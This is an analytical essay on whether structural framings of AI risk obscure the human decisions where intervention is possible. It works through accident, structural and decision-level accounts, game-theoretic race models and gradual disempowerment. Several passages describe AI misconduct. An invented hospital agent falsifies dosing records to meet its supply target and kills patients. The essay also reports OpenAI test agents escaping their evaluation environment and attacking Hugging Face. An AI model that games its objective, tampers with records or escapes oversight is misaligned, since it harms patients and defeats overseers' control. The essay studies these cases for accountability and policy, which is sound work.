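# Does systemic framing of AI risk hide the human decisions where intervention is possible?

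## What accident, structural and decision-level accounts of AI risk say

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) agree more about which harms to fear than about what would cause them. Some expect a technical failure that nobody intended. Some point to competition between companies and between states, which rewards speed and penalizes caution. Others emphasize particular decisions, such as approving a release, cutting a test short or lobbying against a law. The disagreement matters for policy because people who explain a risk differently tend to propose different ways of reducing it. Explanations based on competition and institutions are called structural or systemic. Their critics say they hide the people who make the decisions, and therefore where someone could intervene.

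An invented case helps show how the accounts differ. A company sells hospitals an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, to manage their drug supplies. The company had planned eight weeks of testing, but the agent was tested for only three. A month after release, a supplier's database goes down. The agent cannot complete its orders, so it rewrites dosing records in forty hospitals until the remaining stock appears sufficient. Nurses follow the altered records for two days, and patients die.

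### One event, told three ways

The accident account focuses on the agent. Its developers had trained it to keep orders moving, and no test had simulated a long outage. When one happened, the agent met its target in a way they had not imagined. The remedies are engineering ones: simulating outages, monitoring what the agent changes, and barring it from dosing records.

The structural account starts earlier, with competition between sellers. Two rivals had announced similar agents for the same quarter, and hospitals sign five-year contracts, so whoever sold first would keep the market. No law set a minimum testing period. The health ministry had drafted such a rule but shelved it a year before, after the sellers objected. If this company had kept to its eight weeks of testing, the hospitals would have bought a rival's agent tested for three. Each firm did what was best for itself and all ended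 up worse off, a situation known as a multipolar trap. A remedy would have to bind every seller at once.

A decision-level account of the same case includes the officers' choices. After three weeks, the head of testing wrote to the chief executive that the outage simulations had not begun and asked for the remaining five weeks. The chief executive refused, although the contracts allowed late delivery for a penalty of two per cent. The head of product gave the agent permission to alter dosing records because it made demonstrations run more smoothly, although the pilot version had never needed that permission. The board approved the release without asking for the test results. On this account, the remedies apply to specific offices: a veto for the head of testing, personal liability for executives, and test reports that go straight to the board.

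These tellings are compatible. The only friction is over foresight, and even there the head of testing foresaw an untested condition, not what the agent would do in it. What separates them is the kind of cause each one treats as the explanation:

- An **accident account** explains risk by the unintended failure of a technical system, or of the organisation that runs it.
- A **structural account** explains risk by incentives, competition and institutions, and not by one actor's error or malice.
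- A **decision-level account** explains risk by who chose what, when, and what else they could have done.

People explain real incidents in these different ways too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI employee gave the accident account, telling Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that nobody can patch every single thing a creative AI might do. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security firm, said OpenAI had grown very fast and cared more about beating rivals than about protecting its own systems, as 杨 (2026) reports in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. California then sued, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and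 calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Although the purpose of a lawsuit is to assign responsibility, the complaint also blames an internal culture of growth before safety, and so mixes the decision-level account with the structural one.

### Where the structural category came from

Much of the accident account's present form comes from machine-learning research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. By the end of the 2010s, analysts commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, in which someone uses AI for a harmful purpose.

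Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this split looks only at the last step in a causal chain: the person who misused the technology, or the system that misbehaved. Policy then gathers around that last step, in the form of guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. Often the chain is much longer, they argued, and the openings for policy more numerous. Their historical illustration was the European railways before 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the two authors acknowledged.)

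An analyst who thinks in terms of accidents or misuse asks what would have happened if one agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, had behaved differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the level of risk would have stayed about the same. Its proponents suggested that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Since the assumption is only about many situations, whether it holds in a particular case remains open.

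Zwetsloot and Dafoe described how AI and the structure in which people act can influence each other. If AI helped one state to find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting. Structure can also shape what people do with AI. Their example was the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

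That founding example involves a good deal of human agency. It includes what the engineers did, and the structural part of the explanation gives their reasons without settling whether those reasons excuse them.

Whittlestone and a co-author loosened the category further in a later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They described "structural" as primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, rather than a fixed list of risks. Because almost any accident or misuse has incentives somewhere behind it, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it. The post kept two looser groupings, AI risks with structural causes and risks outside AI that AI makes worse, and allowed both to overlap with accidents and misuse. A reader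 objected to its treatment of the Uber crash as partly an accident, arguing that the engineers had "made a decision" to put looking good ahead of safety. In the discussion that followed, the post's lead author partly gave up on the categories, saying that when things go wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture.

Many writers still use "structural" for a class of events rather than a perspective. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised, which makes sense only for events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, but its "systemic" category covers threats that no single actor intended, and so identifies no responsible party.

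*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, gives the most careful version of the structural account. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that a change in one person's behaviour, or in one system's alignment or safety controls, would not by itself have prevented. It adds that its risk areas overlap and that many real scenarios will be mixtures. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations no individual could have prevented the harm alone. The 2025 paper makes this true of every structural harm by definition, since a harm that one person could have prevented would be classified elsewhere. The definition cannot settle which real dangers are structural, so that question remains open.

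### Three claims inside one charge

"Systemic framing hides decisions" runs together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

**The omission claim** is that structural descriptions of AI risk leave out choices that people made. Some of the language used in these descriptions fits the claim. In its summary of the risk areas, the DeepMind paper describes structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organisations may drift toward failure through organisational dynamics and "not through negligence or malice", which rules out more than a structural argument needs to. Companies can talk this way too. In *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, Moon (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure of further misbehaviour by its models and quoted the company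 on what "the industry" had not yet solved.

The Uber example suggests the opposite, and so does a survey of expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant raised the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers for the loss of human agency to the highest level, because developers set the objectives and constraints that everyone downstream inherits. The expert called that responsibility "structural". One expert's comment proves little about the field, but it shows that a person can use the word "structural" and still name who is responsible.

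Nor do structural accounts have a monopoly on omission. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that draws together existing lists of AI risks, coded what the original authors presented as the cause of each risk. An AI system was the cause in 42% of cases, humans in 38% and something else in 20%. An author who makes the AI the cause can lose sight of its makers just as easily. (Whether the word "accident" lets people off is a dispute of its own, which Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, took up.)

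**The lever claim** is that structural accounts yield fewer or worse levers. A lever here is a risk-reducing measure that a named actor can take. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their paper partly because these are much harder for an AI developer to address, often requiring new norms or institutions. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of AI policy in Africa, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) argue that national parliaments and presidents cannot govern such risks alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, by contrast, promised that a structural account would provide more openings for policy. Both sides may be right, since a longer causal chain can offer more levers in total but fewer that any one actor can use alone.

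**The fatalism claim** is that people who hear structural accounts come to believe that human action cannot change the outcome. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often presented AI development as unavoidable. William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause or curb the technology were unfeasible, and the study traces his view to a belief in inevitability. Transcripts can show that someone expressed both views, but they are weaker evidence that one led to the other. Calling an outcome inevitable is also a stronger claim than saying it has structural causes, because someone who blames incentives may think that different incentives would bring a different result. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, for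 example, ended by citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as grounds for hope.

The hospital case shows that the claims can be true independently of each other. A law requiring eight weeks of testing would be a good intervention even if its drafters had never heard of the head of product. A journalist could name every officer and still leave readers without hope by adding that any replacement would have done the same.

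### What counts as a decision point

To test any of this, one needs a way to tell a real decision from a moment that merely looks like one in retrospect. A decision point, as the term applies here, has four parts:

1. **An identifiable actor.** A person or body with the authority to act, such as an executive, a board or a ministry. "The market" does not qualify.
2. **A real alternative.** Another course was open at the time, at a cost the actor could bear.
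3. **Knowledge available at the time.** The actor knew of the danger, or had the means of knowing.
4. **A difference to the outcome.** The other course would have prevented the harm or made it less likely.

The chief executive in the hospital case clearly meets the first three parts of the test. There was a written request for five more weeks, and delay would have cost two per cent. How much the decision changed the outcome depends on which outcome one means. Outage simulations would probably have exposed the fault, so these patients would probably have lived. But if the hospitals had turned to a rival's equally untested agent instead, the danger to patients in general might have been almost the same. This is the problem of replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if one actor refrained.

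The head of product is a clearer case on that point. An agent without permission to alter dosing records could not have caused this harm, whatever rivals were selling. The case is weaker on knowledge, because nobody had warned the head of product. A commenter on Whittlestone's post offered a legal scale that runs from intent, through a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance the actor should have known about), to accident, where nobody could have expected the actor to know. On this scale, the chief executive looks reckless and the head of product looks negligent. The engineer who set the agent's training target may belong at the accident end.

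The ministry was an identifiable body that could have issued its rule, and its own draft described the danger. The rule would also have bound the company's rivals, so replaceability is hardly an issue. The ministry's decision is therefore the strongest decision point in the example, and it appears in the structural account but not in the one about the company's officers.

The test gives less clear answers for the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The actors are therefore known, at least by role, and they had an alternative if they had the authority to take it. How much of the alert they understood is less clear. As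 for whether stopping the evaluation would have changed the outcome, OpenAI conceded only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If the agents that attacked in July came from the same evaluation, stopping it would very likely have prevented the attack.

Executives had made an earlier choice about monitoring. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the attack, that monitoring during tests was inadequate. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and according to the employees no extra security protocols followed. The executives therefore knew of the problem and could have improved the monitoring.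 Better monitoring could plausibly have caught the escape, since Booth's source at OpenAI said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. It is less clear which executives were involved. Employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, but that does not establish who answered the emails. A spokesman told the Times that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously.

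Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which advocacy groups sue five AI developers, cites the chief executives' own warnings, including the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These statements are good evidence that the leaders knew what kind of danger they were dealing with, but poor evidence that anyone knew of a hole in a particular test environment. An alert or an employee's email would be much stronger evidence of that specific knowledge.

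An earlier decision concerned the law. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI companies to disclose safety incidents only when they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, says that the legislature's version would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. If he is right, a different decision could have led to more disclosure, but it is doubtful that it would have prevented the attack. If a stricter law had been in force in time, outsiders might have learned about the earlier escapes that Booth's source said had been going on for a while, but whether anyone would have acted on the news is guesswork.

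## Multipolar traps: how competition can make everyone take risks no one wants

In the hospital case, a more cautious chief executive might only have lost the contracts to a rival, leaving patients in much the same danger. The argument for blaming competition rather than character is that replacing the people without changing the competition would leave the risk about the same.

The best-known description of multipolar traps is Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander uses the name Moloch, after a god of child sacrifice who appears in an Allen Ginsberg poem, for whatever keeps people in arrangements they all hate. The blogger Sean Goedecke ranks the essay among the most influential writing of this century for AI researchers.

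In a multipolar trap, several parties compete for one thing, such as sales, and get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value, such as time for testing. Those who take the chance win customers from those who refuse, until the others copy them or go out of business. Once everyone has done the same, nobody is ahead of where they began, and the testing time is gone. In one of Alexander's examples, a coffee plantation's competitors discover a toxic pesticide that raises yields. Customers can't tell it has been used, and the regulator has not yet acted. A grower who refuses to spray has higher costs than the others, even if the others are decent people.

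Alexander also asked why the world is not already much worse. He listed four restraints: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination through laws and customs. He feared that technology would weaken most of them. The need to please customers matters for AI because it can lead companies to compete on safety. Parents pay extra for a safer car seat, for example, so manufacturers compete to sell one. But competition reduces safety when buyers cannot see the danger or when it falls on someone else, and a large AI disaster would mostly harm people who had not bought the product.

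### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, describes this mechanism precisely. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A does better by rushing either way. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Liv Boeree described Moloch as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and most people who use the metaphor understand it this way.

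Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and suggests trying 95%. In this game that would not be enough. Each developer would have to give the other's payoff more than a third of the weight it gives its own before being careful became the better choice. A little concern for others has more effect when outsiders stand to lose. If a lone rusher would cause the public a loss of 100, a developer who gives that loss a weight of 5% subtracts 5 from its payoff of 4, and no longer wants to rush. But if the rival is already rushing, the public may suffer the loss anyway, so the developer has much less reason to hold back.

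Now change the payoffs:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching B's choice, getting 4 rather than 3 if B is careful and 2 rather than 0 if B rushes. There are now two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Both developers prefer the careful one, but which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

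If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* to A on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so being careful is better for A when *p* is above two thirds. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this kind of game a trust dilemma and point out that the threshold falls as the gap between the good and the bad outcome widens. If the reward for joint care rises from 4 to 10, the threshold falls to about 22%.

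The two games need different remedies. In the first, a promise to be careful is worthless without a penalty, because each side gains by breaking it. In the second, neither side wants to cheat a partner who keeps the promise, so inspection may be enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) goes further, holding that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, the traditional name for games like the second one. Expectations also matter more in the second game. Anyone who convinces both developers that the other is rushing helps to start the race, so promoters of the race narrative have a causal role that they would not have in the first game.

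Repetition can turn one game into the other. Suppose the developers play the first game repeatedly, and once one has rushed, the other rushes in every later round. A developer that rushes while the other is careful then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If the chance of another round is above one third, staying careful gives a higher expected total. Companies that release a new model every few months are in something like this position. Repetition doesn't help if one round ends the contest for good, and people who fear a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, usually believe that one round would.

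Goedecke concludes from the essay that, in the long run, the only way out of a multipolar trap is for one party to win. Alexander hoped for a benevolent AI ruler. Neither game requires a single winner, because two developers can escape the first with an enforceable contract and the second with good reasons to trust each other.

### How much safety survives a race

Real developers can be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which each team chooses how far to cut its precautions. It has five variables:

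- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When it is high, skill decides the race and skimping gains little.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

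Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 in a disaster.

Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team was going to win 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins have now become riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

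*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams gamble most. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows: *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. With *µ* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

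| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the weak teams that take risks are unlikely to win a crowded race. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

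The authors were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. In 2013 they thought real teams were close to that state, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with most major releases, so the columns on the right probably describe today's teams better.

These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, the more enmity a team feels toward its rivals, the less it prefers a rival's win to a disaster. At the maximum enmity of 1, it regards the two as equally bad. Few people would say that about human extinction, and the assumption pushes the results toward recklessness.

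Some of these conditions are easier to change than others. Armstrong and colleagues thought technology largely determines how much capability matters, although funders could favour research paths where skimping on safety gains little. Enmity is easier to reduce: teams can build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge, which also reduces the number of teams. Information is harder to control, and secrecy can damage the trust that lowers enmity. Teams could also agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium.

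Each team's safety level is also a choice, and the model leaves more room for that choice than the word "equilibrium" suggests. A single team cannot make the race safe, but it can make it noticeably safer while giving up little of its expected payoff. When two teams are at full enmity, with *µ* at 1, and have no information, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team raises its level to 0.6 and the other stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to about 46%, and the more careful team's expected payoff drops by less than 3%. The other team's best reply is then to raise its own level to about 0.56, which lowers the risk to roughly 42%. Armstrong and colleagues did not work through this case, but it follows from their assumptions.

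### A race in the laboratory

Models rely on assumptions about how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants to race each other. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

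The data supported none of the hypotheses the two researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a 90% maximum risk rushed about as often as those facing 60%. Players' taste for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so or when they had fallen behind, and they were generally more careful when ahead.

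This is some evidence that competition matters more than character, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show how the same people would have behaved without one. Taste for risk is also a narrow measure of character, since it leaves out honesty, ambition and concern for others. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round, before their opponent had done anything, tended to choose it later too, which looks like a difference between people. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas the fear about AI is that everyone would be harmed.

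### Free in the short run, selected in the long run

Competition may eventually remove a careful developer, even if it can survive for a while. Allan Dafoe, whose later work helped to define structural risk, developed this idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinists hold that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Their opponents point to cases where people's interests and quarrels settled what engineers built. Dafoe argued that both can be right, at different scales. Someone who studies one organisation over a few years will find people with real alternatives. Over generations and across many states, societies that pass up a technology that brings wealth or military strength tend to lose ground to those that adopt it, or end up copying them. Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

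Japan's Tokugawa rulers, for example, restricted contact with the outside world for more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades a new government was building railways, a conscript army and a modern navy. The Tokugawa rulers had a real choice to keep the country isolated until foreign military power took it away.

It also lasted two hundred years. Selection works only after competitors have had time to pull ahead, so Dafoe's theory does not imply that a company must release a model this quarter. If the dangerous period of AI development lasts five or ten years, most of the decisions that matter may come before selection takes effect, while people are still free to choose. The theory applies to those decisions only if a small lead quickly becomes permanent.

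### The "suicide region"

The most pessimistic recent version of the trap makes that assumption. *The Nuclear Fallacy*, published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discusses the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost all mental work. It places the US and China in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Nuclear deterrence worked because a first strike would have brought retaliation. With AGI, the article argues, the winner takes everything while the risk of ruin is shared, so "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

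The term comes from a paper from the previous month, and *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) gives the reasoning in full. Suppose a working AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deployment costs 10, there is a 50% chance that the system is safe, and if it is not, both sides lose 1,000. The first to deploy can expect 50 − 500 − 10 = −460, while a side that waits as its rival deploys can expect −500. Going first is better by 40, even though it is a terrible bet. If the disaster were ten times worse, going first would still be better by 40, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a side goes first or waits. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightened everyone, would not by itself stop the race.

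Good intentions can make this worse. If one side believes its own system would be safe 60% of the time and its rival's only 50%, its advantage from going first rises from 40 to 150. The extra incentive grows with the size of the disaster it fears, so the most worried developer may hurry the most. Tan interprets the public justifications of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI this way. Character matters again here, because people can be wrong to believe they would be safer than their rivals.

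The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one side holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. If both sides would wait instead, holding back is worth 0 rather than −500, and the size of the disaster matters a great deal. His result therefore applies when each side is fully replaceable, but it does not show that the US and China are in that situation. Tan also proposes ways out of the trap, including making developers financially liable for a catastrophe, verifying what rivals are doing, and sharing the prize. If the two sides split the 100 equally, going first gains nothing and still loses 10.

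Katzke and Futerman start from much the same premises and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its maker if the maker lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. States that care above all about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds it, which is the second game. This conclusion depends on states putting survival first. A leader who wants dominance and is confident of controlling the system would still rank a lone victory first, and would be playing the first game.

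Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the game vary with the circumstances. In their model two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, with none. The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning safely:

- If both think it bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
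- If the perceived cost is low, especially when the two are nearly level, both race.
- In between there is a zone where each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
- There is also a lopsided case, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sees its chance and races.

A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, and so does moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

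In Roussel and colleagues' model, beliefs about the danger can change the game because a state that pauses removes some of that danger. In Tan's model a pause removes none, so the cancellation makes those beliefs irrelevant. Roussel and colleagues' model seems to describe a race between two large states better, since few others could complete the technology if both stopped. Their claim that opinion is already moving toward a pause is less secure, because it rests largely on open letters and polls, while the beliefs in the model are those of heads of government. Their assumption that there is no risk during a pause is also too generous.

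### Does "Moloch" stand in for capitalism?

Another objection is that the metaphor lets people avoid asking who profits. The introduction to Mogi's *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom* blames addictive social media, nuclear arsenals and the AI race on "Molochian dynamics". The sociologist Mark Carrigan found the same habit in an interview with the physicist Max Tegmark, who said that "Moloch is tricking us into doing it". In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse…*, a blog post on their silence about capitalism, Carrigan noted that Tegmark sometimes used the word as a synonym for competition between capitalist firms, and at other times as if Moloch were a real force that explained away people's destructive motives. A political economist, who studies how ownership and power shape markets, would instead ask who owns the companies, what they promised their investors,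 and who wrote the rules they compete under.

This is fair as a criticism of the language, and it applies to the original essay too. Alexander discusses capitalism at length and calls it a big piece of what he means, but he also writes that Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter". No game in this section supports that sentence. A payoff table shows what a player gains or loses by each choice, but it doesn't establish who is to blame. A critic could use the first table to show that a developer rushed for one extra point, and the developer could use it to show that being careful alone would have earned nothing.

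Capitalism is also too narrow an explanation. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it competed in an arms race for forty years, and several of Alexander's examples, such as scientists who chase surprising results, have little to do with profit.

Carrigan's complaint is stronger when applied to the source of the numbers in the table. People set many of the payoffs that game theorists take as given, through contracts, liability law, subsidies and the terms on which investors lend. In the hospital case, selling first was worth so much because hospitals signed five-year contracts. If they had insisted on one-year contracts, a company that finished its tests and came second would have lost one year of sales, and might have accepted that loss.

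## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without anyone deciding to give it up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a disaster with no definite moment, unlike the races described so far, where disaster comes when somebody deploys a system that fails. AI systems mostly do what their owners ask and nobody seizes power, but people still lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state until they cannot get it back. Of all the accounts of AI risk, this one seems the most likely to have no human decisions in it.

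### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these institutions could not run without people. Even a dictator needs farmers to grow food and soldiers who will obey, which limits how badly he can treat them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

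AI could end the dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there will be no such jobs to move to.

Labour has received about 60% of US national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. People are therefore both the main workforce and the main customers, and companies prosper by giving them what they want. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and their influence as customers, unless somebody redistributes the money. Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than one that does not. Firms can copy an AI system at once, whereas a new employee takes years to train, and governments tax and regulate employees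 more heavily than software. Students who expect a profession to disappear will stop training for it, which makes it disappear sooner. Wages may give no early warning. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from two economists, pay rises while people still do the tasks that machines cannot, then collapses before automation is complete.

Ideas have depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it usually died out with them, which limited the harm. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading no matter what happened to its human followers. In a milder outcome, human culture would be in a position like that of many Indigenous cultures in North America today, which share their art and knowledge more widely than before but have little influence over the states they live in.

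David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, gave an example in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, released in January 2026. When OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model, users who had become closely attached to it protested so loudly that the company brought it back. He acknowledged that this was not disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted, but he expects people to demand resources and rights for AI in much the same way.

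Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that got its revenue from AI companies, and used AI to run its offices and police, would have much less to fear from a refusal. It could also use AI surveillance to stop protests before they grew. Duvenaud remarked that in the future nobody will have a big truck to protest with, as Canadian truckers did during the pandemic, when they drove to the capital and honked their horns for weeks to oppose a vaccine rule.

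"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the connections that let these institutions correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, can also do damage. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public opinion, and AI companies will have more money to do the same as their share of the economy grows. In the worst case, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast.

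The gradual disempowerment scenario consists almost entirely of people's decisions, though none of them is a decision to give up human influence. Most of these decisions would fail the test for a decision point. A company that replaces its accountants is an identifiable actor with a real alternative, but it has little reason to foresee a general loss of human control and could do almost nothing to prevent one. A defence minister who replaces the last soldiers capable of refusing an order is in a different position, because the danger is obvious, the minister could keep the soldiers, and the choice changes how much force the government can use against its own citizens.

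The paper explains both decisions by the same incentives and adds, much as Dafoe argued about states, that competitors will eventually displace anyone who resists. This is plausible for accountants, less certain for armies, and weaker still for police forces, which have no foreign competitors. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) leaves people out of its explanation more completely, arguing that once AI systems allocate public resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, and institutions "rationally optimize it away" without any malice. Even without malice, someone would still have to decide to cut the human reviewers.

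### What oil states suggest

The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and much less from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

A government that depends less on its citizens for revenue loses less by treating them badly. In an invented example, a government gets 80 of every 100 in revenue by taxing its citizens' work and spending. If it treats them so badly that a quarter of this activity stops, because they strike, emigrate or hide their income, it loses 20. If oil brings in 90 and the citizens only 10, the same reaction loses it 2.5, one-eighth as much, even though nobody has changed the constitution. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect as oil revenue. Unlike an oil state,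 a state with advanced AI might also not need people as officials and soldiers.

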